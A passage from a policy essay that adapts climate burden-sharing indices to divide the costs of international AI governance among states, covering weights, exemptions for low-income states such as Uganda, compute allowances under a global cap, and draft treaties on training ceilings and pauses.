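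Shue thought these principles all led to the same practical conclusion, that rich industrialised states should bear the costs first, so he didn't need to weigh them against each other. The climate figures for 2010 support this, with industrialised countries having 82% of responsibility and 79% of capacity. For AI, the principles lead to different answers. The United States should pay seven times as much as China if shares are based on compute, but only slightly more if they are based on capacity.

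The obvious objection to dividing the bill by capacity is that bystanders have to pay. At a weight of zero, where only capacity counts, the EU would owe 19.1% of the bill and the United States 21%, although the United States has at least fourteen times as much compute. A defender can reply that duties to help don't depend on fault. For example, a strong swimmer ought to rescue a drowning child no matter who pushed the child in. That seems right in an emergency, but it is less convincing when the person who pushed the child is also there and swims just as well.

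Sacrifice is also a weak guide when the sums are small. A common budget of $1 billion a year would cost 62 cents per American at a weight of zero and $2.12 at a weight of 100%, and neither amount is a hardship. The argument from sacrifice becomes serious for budgets hundreds of times larger, or for countries where public money is already committed to urgent needs.

Caney combines the two principles in a fixed order in *Climate Change and the Duties of the Advantaged* (2010). He argues that polluters should pay for the harm they cause, as long as this doesn't push them into poverty. Those able to pay should cover the rest, such as the effects of emissions by people now dead, and those among them whose wealth came from injustice should pay more of it than the others.

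This suggests a way to derive the weight from the budget. Suppose that of a $1 billion budget, $700 million goes on testing frontier models and guarding against their misuse, and $300 million on helping poorer governments acquire staff and equipment that they would need in any case. The first part follows compute and the second follows capacity:

United States: 0.7 × 72 + 0.3 × 21.0 = 56.7%

China: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 18.5 = 12.6%

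The weight on responsibility is then 70% because 70% of the spending deals with risks that the owners of compute create. Governments would still argue about which items belong in which part, but that question is more definite than the relative importance of blame and wealth. Basing the weight on spending seems to be the best available way to justify it.

Some critics reject both principles. Eric Posner and David Weisbach, two American law professors, argue in *Climate Change Justice* (2010) that ideas of fault and compensation apply poorly when whole nations have to pay, and that a climate treaty is a poor tool for redistributing wealth. They argue that states will sign a treaty only if it leaves each of them better off than having no treaty.

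On that view, the highest possible weight is the highest one the United States will accept, and the other states have a strong reason to keep it participating. With equal weights, if the United States refused to pay, the others would have to pay nearly twice as much to keep the same budget, and China's share would rise from 14.3% to about 27%. This argument is about bargaining power, so it is little help in judging what would be fair, but it may predict the outcome better than either principle does.

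### Counting wealth twice

Rich countries can afford more chips, so if the index raises their shares for both their incomes and the chips they buy, it appears to count the same wealth twice.

Because the index is an average, counting wealth twice does not double a country's share. If every country's share of compute equaled its share of capacity, the index would equal the capacity share at any weight, and the United States would always owe 21%. But double counting can make the real weight on wealth larger than the stated one.

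The EU's figures limit how much capacity can count beyond its stated weight in the index. Suppose that a fraction k of the world's compute is distributed among countries in proportion to their capacity, and the rest is distributed for other reasons. The EU has 19.1% of world capacity, so it must have at least 19.1 × k percent of the compute. It has no more than about 5%, so k can be at most about 5/19.1, or 0.26. In an index with equal weights, capacity then counts for its stated 50% plus at most 26% of the other half, or about 63% in total.

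To bring the weight on wealth back down to 50%, the weight on responsibility would have to rise to 0.5/(1 − 0.26), or 68%. The American index would rise nine points to 55.5%, while China's would fall to 12.8% and the EU's to 9.6%. Rich countries are the most likely to complain about double counting, but correcting for it would help the EU and raise the American share.

The EU's share of compute is uncertain. A higher figure would allow a larger k, but the correction would then also have to be larger, and it would still raise the American share. Wealth alone can't explain why two economies with similar capacity have such different amounts of compute.

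The objection is stronger against the climate index, where capacity and responsibility are much more alike. That overlap let Athanasiou and colleagues accept a 1990 start date, but in the AI index capacity can't serve as a proxy for compute.

### Whether a range is enough

A more basic complaint is that the weights are arbitrary, so the 46.5% looks precise but rests on a guess. Haag (2025), in *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies*, a Federal Reserve note, warns that most comparisons of countries' AI strength rely on indices that combine several measures, and that biases in the weighting can hide important differences. The single figure of 46.5% for the United States does hide the difference between 21% and 72%.

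The two halves of the index could also be combined differently. Baer and colleagues changed their method between editions, adopting the weighted sum because it was simpler and gave more reasonable results for outlier countries. With the groups in the first table, multiplying the two shares, taking the square root and rescaling the results to 100% would give the United States about 45.5% and China 15.9%. These shares are close to the reference case. But unlike the weighted sum, a multiplied index changes when countries are grouped differently, and it would give a rich country with no chips a share of zero.

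Athanasiou and colleagues answer the charge of arbitrariness by using a range of defensible settings. They reject both the view that fairness is merely a matter of opinion and the view that one formula is correct. If every defensible setting leads to the same verdict on a country's offer, the choice between them doesn't affect that verdict.

A test of the EU's climate pledge shows how this works. In 2014 the EU proposed to cut its emissions to at least 40% below their 1990 level, which was estimated to be about 2 billion tonnes less than it would otherwise emit in 2030. Its fair share of the global effort that year was 22% in the high case and 16% in the low case. If every other country made an offer as large relative to its fair share, the world would cut between 9.1 and 12.5 billion tonnes. Even the weakest of the test's three global targets required 25.3 billion. The EU's offer was too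 small in both cases, so the conclusion did not depend on which one was right.

The same test would work for an AI pledge. Suppose the United States offered $100 million a year towards a common safety programme. Its share ranges from 29.3% to 60.8% depending on the weight, so the offer would match its share of a worldwide total between $165 million and $342 million. If governments agreed that the programme needed $1 billion, the offer would be too small at any weight in the range. If they agreed on $250 million, the weight would determine whether the offer was large enough.

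The ends of the range, 25% and 75%, are arbitrary and have no specific philosophical basis. The climate researchers avoided this problem by not varying the weights. They thought their low case was easier to criticize than their high case, mainly because it has no threshold, and the same criticism applies equally to the AI low case. Restoring the $12,000 threshold at a weight of 25% raises the American share from 29.3% to 33.8%.

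A range is more useful for judging offers than for collecting money, because each state must be billed a single amount. On a $1 billion budget, the gap between the low and high cases is $315 million for the United States alone. Negotiators could narrow the gap considerably without agreeing on a theory of justice. If they agreed only that the weight should lie between 40% and 60%, with the other choices as in the reference case, the United States would owe between $414 million and $516 million, and China between $134 million and $151 million.

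## When low-income states owe nothing

The low-income states together have an index share of about 0.005% in the reference case. On a common budget of $1 billion a year, their 640 million people would owe roughly $45,000 in total. Even a state with a tiny share receives a bill and may lose rights if it doesn't pay. The index almost never produces an exact zero by itself, so governments that want one have to add a rule. The obvious rules all exempt some people who could easily pay.

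### Why the formula rarely gives zero

The threshold applies to individuals, so a country has some capacity if even one resident earns more than $12,000. Fairland, where everyone earns $5,000, has none, while Unfairland has some because of its very rich 1%.

No real country has Fairland's distribution. The lognormal curve can't produce a capacity of zero either, unless the Gini coefficient is zero, because its upper tail never ends. For a country of 10 million people with an average income of $1,000 and a Gini of 0.40, the formula gives a capacity of 25 cents per person, or $2.5 million in total. If the country had no AI chips, it would owe about $11 of a $1 billion budget. That figure is unreliable, since a single resident with an income of $2.6 million would double it.

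The climate index gave similarly small obligations. Baer and colleagues projected that the least developed countries would have a combined income of $1,549 billion in 2020, with $82 billion of it above the threshold. These countries would owe about $1 billion of a $944 billion bill, or 0.06% of their national income, compared with 1.51% for the United States.

A country is more likely to have exactly zero responsibility for AI than for climate. Every country burns some fuel, and the least developed countries had 0.04% of the world's climate responsibility in 2010, but many poor countries may have no recorded AI chips. If the index weights responsibility and capacity equally, a state with zero responsibility still owes something unless its capacity is also zero.

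### Uganda and India

Uganda is a reasonable test case because it is poor but not among the very poorest. The World Bank defines low-income economies as those with a national income per person of $1,135 or less in 2024, at market exchange rates. Country Compare's *Uganda* (2026), which uses the Bank's data, lists Uganda's GDP as $1,078 per person and its population as 50.0 million.

Uganda's average income in 2024 was $2,880 in purchasing-power dollars at 2021 prices, according to CEIC's *Uganda Gross Domestic Product*, which also relays World Bank data. American consumer prices rose by about 16% between 2021 and 2024, so this is $3,334 in the same dollars as the threshold. Knoema gives Uganda's Gini coefficient as 0.427 for 2019. The table shows the capacity formula applied to these figures and to the reference-case inputs for India, assuming that Uganda has no counted compute and India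 has 1% of the world's.

| | Uganda | India |
|---|---|---|
| Average income | $3,334 | $11,200 |
| Gini | 0.427 | 0.255 |
| Spread of log incomes, s | 0.797 | 0.460 |
| People above $12,000 | 2.2% (1.1 million) | 35% (511 million) |
| Fraction of income they receive | 11.3% | 53.2% |
| Capacity per person | $109 | $1,730 |
| National capacity | $5.4 billion | $2,510 billion |
| Share of world capacity | 0.0045% | 2.1% |
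| Index, equal weights | 0.0023% | 1.55% |
| Share of a $1 billion budget | $23,000 | $15.5 million |

India and Uganda both have average incomes below the threshold, yet India's capacity is more than 450 times Uganda's. India has 29 times as many people, and its average income is close enough to the threshold that over a third of Indians are above it. The effect of exempting "poor countries" therefore depends heavily on whether the exemption covers India.

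Uganda's result is rough because it is sensitive to the income estimate used. An International Monetary Fund estimate from October 2024, reproduced in StatisticsTimes' *GDP per capita of Uganda* (2024), puts average income at $3,642. That is only 9% higher than the figure above, but using it raises Uganda's capacity by 35% and brings its bill to about $31,000.

The calculation also suggests that the earlier figure for all low-income states is too low. Uganda has 8% of the group's population but about half of its estimated $11 billion capacity. A single income curve for 640 million people can easily miss the better-off countries. Raising the group's Gini from 0.40 to 0.45 increases its capacity to about $25 billion. Its share of a $1 billion budget then rises from $45,000 to about $106,000, which is still only about 0.01% of the budget.

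### Rules that produce a zero

The simplest way to exempt poor states is to apply the threshold to a country's average income. Capacity is then the average minus $12,000, multiplied by the population, and any country with an average below $12,000 has none. Southern climate negotiators used similar reasoning to argue for exemptions. Baer and colleagues rejected this method because rich people could "hide behind the poor" in their own countries. Fairland and Unfairland would both have zero capacity, although Unfairland's richest residents earn $401,000 each.

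Uganda would owe nothing under this rule. India would still owe 0.5% because of its compute, but its capacity would count as zero, which would remove the obligations of its 511 million people above the threshold. If each of the other country groups counts as one country, the American index rises from 46.5% to 47.3% and the Chinese index from 14.3% to 14.6%. India's exemption might not last long, because its average income needs to rise by only 7% to reach the threshold. The capacity-based part of its obligation would then grow gradually from zero.

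Governments could instead keep the personal threshold and waive any share below a fixed minimum, such as 0.01%. That would exempt Uganda and leave India's bill unchanged, but it could also exempt small, rich countries. A principality of 40,000 people with an average income of $150,000 has about $5.5 billion of capacity, almost the same as Uganda. To avoid exempting it too, the waiver would have to cover only low-income states.

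If the exemption is based on the World Bank's income groups, a state could lose it after only a small rise in income. UDLAP Observatorio Global's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) reports that the Bank moved Togo and five other economies into higher groups in its July 2026 update. Togo would have lost its exemption when it left the low-income group, even if its residents were barely richer than the year before. A transition period of a few years would soften the change and, because the bills are so small, would cost the other states very little.

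An index based only on responsibility also assigns zero to every state without counted compute. Uganda would owe nothing, but so would a rich country that rents its computing from abroad. A country with 10 million residents, an average income of $70,000 and no AI chips has a capacity of $580 billion, so at equal weights it owes about $2.4 million of a $1 billion budget. With capacity removed from the index, it owes nothing, like Uganda. This rule is the worst of the three for protecting poor people because it ignores income.

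### When a poor state hosts a foreign data centre

A low-income state's zero share under a responsibility-only index is also fragile, because a foreign company can end it by building a data centre there. Suppose an American company installs 20,000 H100-equivalents in Uganda. If the data centre used as much power per H100-equivalent as the site planned near Atlanta, it would need about 20 megawatts, which is small by current standards. Its computing capacity would equal 0.1% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

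Under the location rule, Uganda's index rises by 0.05 percentage points. Its share of a $1 billion budget rises from $23,000 to about $523,000, even if no Ugandan has become richer or used the chips. About 900 H100-equivalents would double the original $23,000.

Under the location rule, a country that starts with almost no compute pays an extra $25 a year for each chip it hosts. The United States would pay only $7 for an additional chip on the same budget, because it already has 72% of the world's compute and a new chip adds less to its share.

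Uganda could pass the cost on to the company. At the $35,000 a chip that xAI paid for Colossus, the hardware would cost $700 million, so an annual levy of $500,000 would hardly affect the decision to build. But the government would need to include the levy in the contract, and it might already have promised the company low taxes. If the common budget were $100 billion, the charge would be $50 million a year, nearly 0.1% of Uganda's GDP, and hosting might be a bad bargain unless the company paid.

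A limit on poor states' shares would protect Uganda, but it would also let companies elsewhere keep chips out of the index by placing them in those states. If Uganda's index could never exceed 0.01%, it would reach the limit with about 3,100 chips. Uganda would owe no more for two million chips than for 3,100, and other states would cover the difference whether or not they had anything to do with the chips. It seems better to count foreign-owned chips in low-income states towards the owner's country, which removes the new charge from Uganda while keeping the chips in the index.

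### What the United Nations charges

The regular budget of the United Nations shows how governments already divide a common bill among rich and poor states. The UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) sets each member's percentage for 2025 to 2027. It starts from national income at market exchange rates, subtracts part of the external debt of countries that aren't rich, and then gives a discount to countries with low average incomes:

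discount = 80% × (1 − average income / threshold)

The UN gives a discount to member states whose income per person is below the average for all members, which was $11,473 in one of the calculations in the UN Committee on Contributions' *Report of the Committee on Contributions* (2024). A state with half that average gets a 40% discount. At Uganda's $1,078, the discount would be 72%. States above the threshold pay for these discounts through a 13.6% surcharge, so a state's bill jumps when it crosses the threshold. The personal threshold in the AI index avoids that jump because capacity rises smoothly with income.

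After the discount, the General Assembly applies three limits. Every member pays at least 0.001%, no least developed country pays more than 0.01%, and no member pays more than 22%. The minimum raises very small shares, whereas a waiver would cancel them.

The table compares the UN rates with the AI index under different rules. All figures are percentages of the common budget.

| | Uganda | India | China | United States |
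|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI index, reference case | 0.0023 | 1.55 | 14.3 | 46.5 |
| AI index, threshold on average income | 0 | 0.5 | 14.6 | 47.3 |
| AI index, responsibility only | 0 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 72.0 |
| UN scale, 2025–2027 | 0.010 | 1.106 | 20.004 | 22.000 |

Uganda's UN rate is more than four times its index share in the reference case, even though Uganda gets a large discount and is at the ceiling for least developed countries. The UN discount reduces the amount due on national income, while the index's personal threshold excludes nearly all of Uganda's income before the share is calculated. The 25 low-income countries listed in ASPNR's *World Bank Low-Income and Lower-Middle-Income Countries (FY2026)* have UN rates totalling 0.094%. On a $1 billion AI budget, the UN scale would charge them $940,000, between nine and twenty-one times as much as the AI index.

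Bangladesh pays 0.010% of the UN budget because its share is capped as a least developed country, while Kenya pays 0.037% with an economy roughly a quarter of the size. The United States benefits most from the UN ceilings. Using updated data in 2024, the UN Committee on Contributions found that the 22% ceiling moved 3.283 percentage points of the budget from the United States to other countries, while the ceiling for least developed countries moved 0.219 points.

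Some committee members complain that the discount for low incomes is too broad. Nearly a third of the relief goes to 51 upper-middle-income states. The discount shifts about eight points of the budget in total, but it would shift only 0.131 points if the threshold were the World Bank's limit for low-income countries. Most of the cost to other states therefore comes from extending relief beyond the poorest states to larger and richer ones.

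### Rich residents and small bills

A complete exemption for low-income states also protects their rich residents. Baer and colleagues gave the example of Mukesh Ambani, then the world's 14th richest man, who was building a home in Mumbai at an estimated cost of half a billion dollars. They saw no reason to exempt his income while counting all of a middle-class American's. The objection is strong for India, where a full exemption would move $15.5 million of a $1 billion budget to other states.

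This argument is weaker for Uganda. The country's $23,000 bill is two cents for each of the 1.1 million people above the threshold, while the American bill would be about $1.39 per person above it. Charging Uganda also doesn't guarantee that rich Ugandans will pay. Baer and colleagues concede that a treaty can't dictate how governments divide the cost among their residents, so the money could come from a sales tax or the budget for clinics.

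The argument against charging is that collection may cost more than it raises. In its peacekeeping bills for January 2026, the UN charged Nauru and Palau a net $148 each for one observer force (United Nations, *Peacekeeping Assessments*, 2026). The Convention on Biological Diversity (2025) billed Burkina Faso $225 for 2025 under its biosafety protocol. Neither document gives the cost of collection, but bank fees and a few hours of officials' time could use up most of such a payment.

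Unpaid bills also create work, and poor states can lose their votes over them. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a member loses its vote in the General Assembly when its arrears reach two years of contributions, unless the Assembly accepts that it couldn't pay. The UN Committee on Contributions considers requests for this exemption every year. In 2024 it recommended that Comoros, São Tomé and Príncipe, and Somalia keep their votes. The three countries' current rates add up to 0.004%.

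Large debtors matter far more to the UN's finances than low-income states do. In October 2025, Cuba's representative said the United States owed more than $1.4 billion to the regular budget (United Nations, 2025). By the start of December, the United States had not paid its 2025 dues, while China had paid in full on 29 October, according to Global Issues' *UN chief warns unpaid dues near $1.6 billion, as budget cuts deepen* (2025). IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts* gives the total for 2026. A state assessed at the minimum rate of 0.001% would owe about $34,500 of that total, and the American arrears were about 40,000 times as large.

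There is still a case for charging every state. The committee describes the minimum rate as the "practical minimum contribution" that members should make, and a government that pays may find it easier to insist on being heard. That could matter in a body that writes rules for AI, a field in which poorer states already complain of having little influence. But a treaty can give every member a vote without charging for it, and the UN's experience suggests that small mandatory payments can put that vote at risk.

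With a budget of $1 billion, it makes sense to waive the bills of low-income states and keep India's. The limit for the waiver should be set in dollars, because collecting a bill doesn't cost less when a state's percentage is smaller. If bills below $100,000 were waived, Uganda would pay nothing until the common budget reached about $4.4 billion. With a budget of $100 billion, Uganda would owe about $2.3 million, or $2 for each person above the threshold, which would be worth collecting.

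## What a share would mean as a limit on compute

Governments could use index shares to limit compute instead of raising money. Baer and colleagues designed the climate index for both purposes, and their arithmetic for turning a share into an emissions limit works unchanged for compute. But the result is perverse, because if governments used this method to halve the world's compute, the United States would end up with nearly all of what remained.

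### The allowance formula

The climate method has three steps. Researchers first forecast each country's emissions without a new agreement and add up the forecasts. The gap between this total and a safe level is the reduction that the world must make. They then divide the reduction among countries by index share, and subtract each country's part from its own forecast. The same steps for AI give:

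allowance = expected compute − index share × global reduction

For 2020, Baer and colleagues put the climate gap at 3.7 billion tonnes of carbon. Under the index, the United States, with a 29% share, would have to cut about 1.1 billion tonnes, China about 380 million and India about 45 million.

### Halving the world's compute

Suppose the world expects to have 100 units of AI compute and governments agree to halve it. In the reference case, the United States has 72 of the units and an index share of 46.5%, while China has 10 units and an index share of 14.25% before rounding. The allowances are:

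United States: 72 − 0.465 × 50 = 48.75

China: 10 − 0.1425 × 50 = 2.9

All other states: 18 − 0.3925 × 50 = −1.6

The United States gives up 32% of its compute, China gives up 71%, and the other states together have to give up more than they have. The result is similar with Epoch AI's older cluster data, which give the United States 75 units and China 15. The American allowance is then 51 units, China's is 6.6 (a 56% cut), and the rest of the world's is −7.6.

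The table compares the climate rule with two alternatives, using the rough compute estimates from the earlier table of weights. All figures are in units of compute.

| | Expected compute | Climate rule, equal weights | Responsibility only | Equal per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72 | 48.8 | 36 | 2.1 |
| China | 10 | 2.9 | 5 | 8.7 |
| EU | 5 | −1.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| India | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 8.9 |
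| Low-income states | 0 | −0.002 | 0 | 3.9 |
| Rest of the world | 12 | −0.8 | 6 | 23.6 |
| World | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The climate rule treats the United States gently because half of each country's index share comes from income, and the United States has much more of the world's compute than of its income. With w as the weight on responsibility, the fraction of its compute that a country must give up is:

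national cut = global cut × (w + (1 − w) × capacity share / compute share)

The last ratio is 0.29 for the United States, 1.85 for China and 3.8 for the EU. A country with a ratio below one always makes a smaller proportional cut than the world as a whole, so the United States would not give up more than half of its compute in this example under any choice of weights. The EU's ratio is high because it is rich and has few chips. Its income adds to its obligation without giving it more compute to cut.

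For carbon, the same formula made rich countries cut the most because their index shares were larger than their shares of future emissions. Those deep cuts left room for poorer countries to grow. AI compute is far more concentrated than income, so the formula has the opposite effect. If governments set the negative allowances to zero and divided the missing 1.85 units among the United States, China and India by index share, the United States would have about 95% of the world's remaining compute, up from 72%.

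### Forecasts as a bargaining tool

The formula starts from expected compute, which makes a large difference when compute is growing 3.3-fold a year. If the 100 units are next year's forecast, the world has about 30 today, so halving the forecast would still let the total grow by 65%. The United States could more than double its compute, from 22 units to 48.75, while China's would fall slightly, from 3.0 to 2.9.

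A government could also gain by exaggerating its forecast. Suppose the world's target stays at 50 units and China forecasts 20 units instead of 10. The global reduction rises from 50 to 60 units, but China bears only 14.25% of the increase, so its allowance rises by almost 8.6 units. The United States would gain about 5.3 units from the same exaggeration. A state with a very small index share would gain nearly all of the amount it added to its forecast.

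Baer and colleagues expected this sort of gaming over emissions. They argued that negotiators already compare every proposed commitment with what a country would have done anyway, so it was better to make countries publish and defend their forecasts. That is reasonable for power stations and steelworks, which take years to build and change total emissions slowly, but less convincing for AI, where an announced data centre may double a small country's compute or may never open.

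### Equal cuts and equal allowances

An index based only on responsibility avoids negative allowances. Every country gives up half of its expected compute, so the United States keeps 36 units and China keeps 5. This rule is easy to explain, but it preserves the present ranking, and a country that has no chips when the agreement starts never gets any. The calculation would leave out the right to develop, which the climate framework was meant to protect.

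Dividing the remaining 50 units equally among the world's people would reverse the ranking. The American allowance would fall by 97%, to 2.1 units. China would lose 13%, and India would be entitled to almost nine times the compute it expected to have. If the 100 units are the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025, Uganda's allowance would be about 61,000 H100-equivalents. Running them would take about 63 megawatts if they used power at the same rate as the site planned near Atlanta.

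Most poor states could not use their allowances soon, so they would probably sell them. The low-income states together would have about 790,000 H100-equivalents to sell, worth $27.5 billion if buyers paid as much for permission to run each one as xAI paid for each of its chips. The price could be very different, but the transfer would be much larger than anything the index would give them. The United States seems very unlikely to agree to a 97% cut, or to buying back the right to run its own data centres.

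A per-person rule also treats compute as a resource to share out, whereas the index divides an effort among countries. Equal shares are easier to justify if the aim is to spread AI's benefits than if it is to reduce its dangers.

### Allowances below zero

Negative allowances were a deliberate part of the climate framework. Baer and colleagues calculated that the EU's emissions allowance would fall below zero around 2022, because its share of the global effort would exceed its own emissions. They called the result a "dual obligation" to make steep cuts at home and pay for more cuts in other countries. China and India, whose own obligations were small enough to meet at home, would make much larger cuts with that money.

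The arrangement makes sense for carbon because a tonne saved in India helps Europe as much as a tonne saved in Germany and may cost less. Poorer countries get cleaner power stations, and richer ones meet targets they couldn't physically meet alone.

Under the halving example, the EU would have to shut down all of its AI chips and would still owe another 1.0 unit, or about 205,000 H100-equivalents. Only the United States, China and India would have positive allowances, and the American one is by far the largest, so European governments would mostly be paying American companies to run fewer chips. At $35,000 a chip, compensating the companies for the hardware alone would cost $7.2 billion, and they would presumably want compensation for lost revenue too. Even the low-income states, which have no counted compute, would owe payment for about 450 chips unless the agreement exempted them.

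A smaller global cut would push fewer allowances below zero. The EU's allowance reaches zero at a global cut of about 41%, India's at 65% and China's at 70%. The United States' allowance never reaches zero, and even under a complete ban it would be 25.5 units on paper, offset by negative allowances elsewhere.

Paying another state to give up compute might work for chips that already exist. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a review of proposed AI agreements, argues that inspectors can rely on a complete shutdown when other methods of monitoring leave doubts, because an operator can cut the power to a whole data centre from one point. The paying state could check that the power stayed off. But a company would switch off its least useful chips first, and retiring 200,000 chips used to recommend videos would do little to reduce the risk from the next frontier model.

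Paying a country to forgo chips it has not yet bought is much less workable. Nobody can prove what a government would have built without the payment, and such payments give governments a reason to announce huge data centres and then offer to cancel them. Baer and colleagues acknowledged a similar problem in carbon markets, where some projects sold emissions reductions that were not real.

They also worried that with trading, rich countries might pay to avoid changes at home, and powerful sellers might obtain permits by depriving poor communities of energy. As a safeguard, they suggested requiring rich countries to cut domestic emissions at least as fast as the world had to cut its total. If an AI agreement imposed that minimum on every state, a global cut of half would require each state to cut by at least half. Each would then cut by exactly half, and the index would have no effect.

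### Caps, ceilings and pauses

The calculations so far concern a cap on total compute, which limits how many chips a country may run for all purposes. A ceiling on training runs limits how many operations a developer may use to train any one model. A pause stops an activity, such as training models larger than today's largest, for a fixed time or until some condition is met.

A country can stay within its cap and still train the most powerful models. The table shows how long various clusters would take to complete a training run, assuming one H100 performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, about half its 8-bit peak. The last two clusters are the Chinese and American allowances under the climate rule, based on the world's stock at the end of 2025.

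| Cluster, H100-equivalents | 10²⁴ operations | 5 × 10²⁶ operations (Grok 4) | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 990 years | 2,000 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 1.6 years | 3.2 years |
| 575,000 (Chinese allowance) | 29 minutes | 10 days | 20 days |
| 9.75 million (American allowance) | Under 2 minutes | 14 hours | 28 hours |

These times are underestimates for the largest clusters, because developers can't yet make millions of scattered chips work efficiently on one model. Even so, China could train a model as large as Grok 4 in weeks or months with 71% less compute. A cap of this size would mainly reduce how many copies of a model a company could run and how many experiments it could try.

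A ceiling limits model size directly, but governments can't divide it by index share. If the world's limit is 10²⁴ operations, giving the United States 46.5% of it would only mean American developers trained somewhat smaller models than everyone else. Different national ceilings would also push developers towards the country with the highest one, and a dangerous model trained there could harm people anywhere. With a common ceiling, governments can use the index only to divide the costs, such as inspectors' salaries or compensation for idle hardware.

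A pause, like a ceiling, can't be divided into shares the way a budget can, because a state can't carry out 14% of a six-month halt. A pause also has to include followers if the leaders want to keep their positions. Chinese models are about 6.5 months behind American ones, so an American halt of that length could remove the lead if Chinese developers continued at their present pace.

### Draft treaties and their ceilings

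*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s would have to put them in a monitored facility. The agreement would also restrict research that could make AI much more capable.

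Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They could reach the monitoring threshold in about a week but would need two years to reach the threshold for the ban. The limit is low enough to cover a well-equipped university department and is about 48 times lower than the small-cluster exemption in the American export rule.

The draft would require latecomers, states whose companies are not near the frontier, to accept the same ceiling as the United States without having trained models above it. Training Grok 4 used 500 times the limit, and the agreement is meant to preserve access to current AI applications, so today's leaders could keep benefiting from models that nobody else would be allowed to match. Latecomers that joined could get security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, while those that refused could face economic sanctions. The council governing the agreement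 would start with only China and the United States as members, but could admit other powerful states later.

Scher and colleagues include latecomers because they think a smaller agreement would fail. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and if both countries stopped, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. This is a good reason for every state to join, but it doesn't show that equal limits are fair. A state that gives up its chance to catch up has a strong claim to compensation from those already ahead.

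Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, compare this draft with seven other proposals. The strict ceilings range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, and some proposals limit operations per second instead of, or as well as, the total. A ceiling of 10²⁷ would allow each model up to twice the training compute of Grok 4, so latecomers such as Indian or Brazilian developers could in principle catch up with the leaders of 2025, whereas a ceiling of 10²⁴ would keep them far behind.

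A low limit is also harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A hidden cluster of that size could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in little more than a day, while a run of 10²⁷ would take it over three years. To enforce the lower limit, inspectors would therefore need access to many more ordinary-looking buildings in many more countries, including countries with no AI industry.

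Two of the eight proposals include caps on chip production, which would limit the world's total compute. This is practical because so few companies can make the chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces almost all of the advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print them. But none of the policies that Koopmanschap and Barten list would divide the permitted chips among countries, so a production cap would probably send most new chips to the highest bidders, which at present are American companies.

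National allowances would also need a better count of existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has located the facilities that house only about 15% of the world's AI chips, although it has traced most of the rest to an owner. They estimate that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner. China's entire allowance under the climate rule would be 575,000 H100-equivalents, so the unaccounted-for chips could exceed it.

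### Calls to slow down

The best-known call for a pause, an open letter of March 2023, asked developers to stop for six months. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) notes that no pause followed. A later statement from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, called for a ban on superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. The statement attracted more than 50,000 signatures, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. As quoted by Scher and colleagues, it would lift the ban only once there was "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe, together with strong public support.

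The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of 28 July 2026 is more cautious, but its signatories work at the companies that would have to slow down. The software developer Simon Willison counted 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies among them, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The blogger thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

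The letter requests the means to slow down later. It doesn't call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. Fortune (2026) quotes the letter's admission that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow down now. The companies are going to governments because a laboratory that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares to the prisoner's dilemma.

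The letter's core request sets no duties for latecomers. A speed limit that applied only at the frontier would help them, since they could keep catching up while the leaders waited. The leaders would then have the same reason as Scher and colleagues to extend the limit to everyone. Latecomers would therefore be wise to ask about their own position before the tools exist.

International law might give states duties even without a treaty. Druzin and colleagues argue that the precautionary principle and the duty to protect the right to life both require states to regulate AI. Under the precautionary principle, scientific uncertainty is no excuse for ignoring a potentially catastrophic harm. If they are right, Uganda would have to regulate a dangerous AI project on its territory whatever its index share. But the legal status of the precautionary principle is disputed, and a duty to regulate wouldn't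 determine how many chips a state may have.

### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI risks, but neither has proposed limiting its compute. After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

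Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the United States and China to set up a system for notifying each other of incidents rather than comprehensive rules. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warned the other. Before November's talks in Shenzhen, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described similarly modest aims, including sharing good practice for testing advanced models (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

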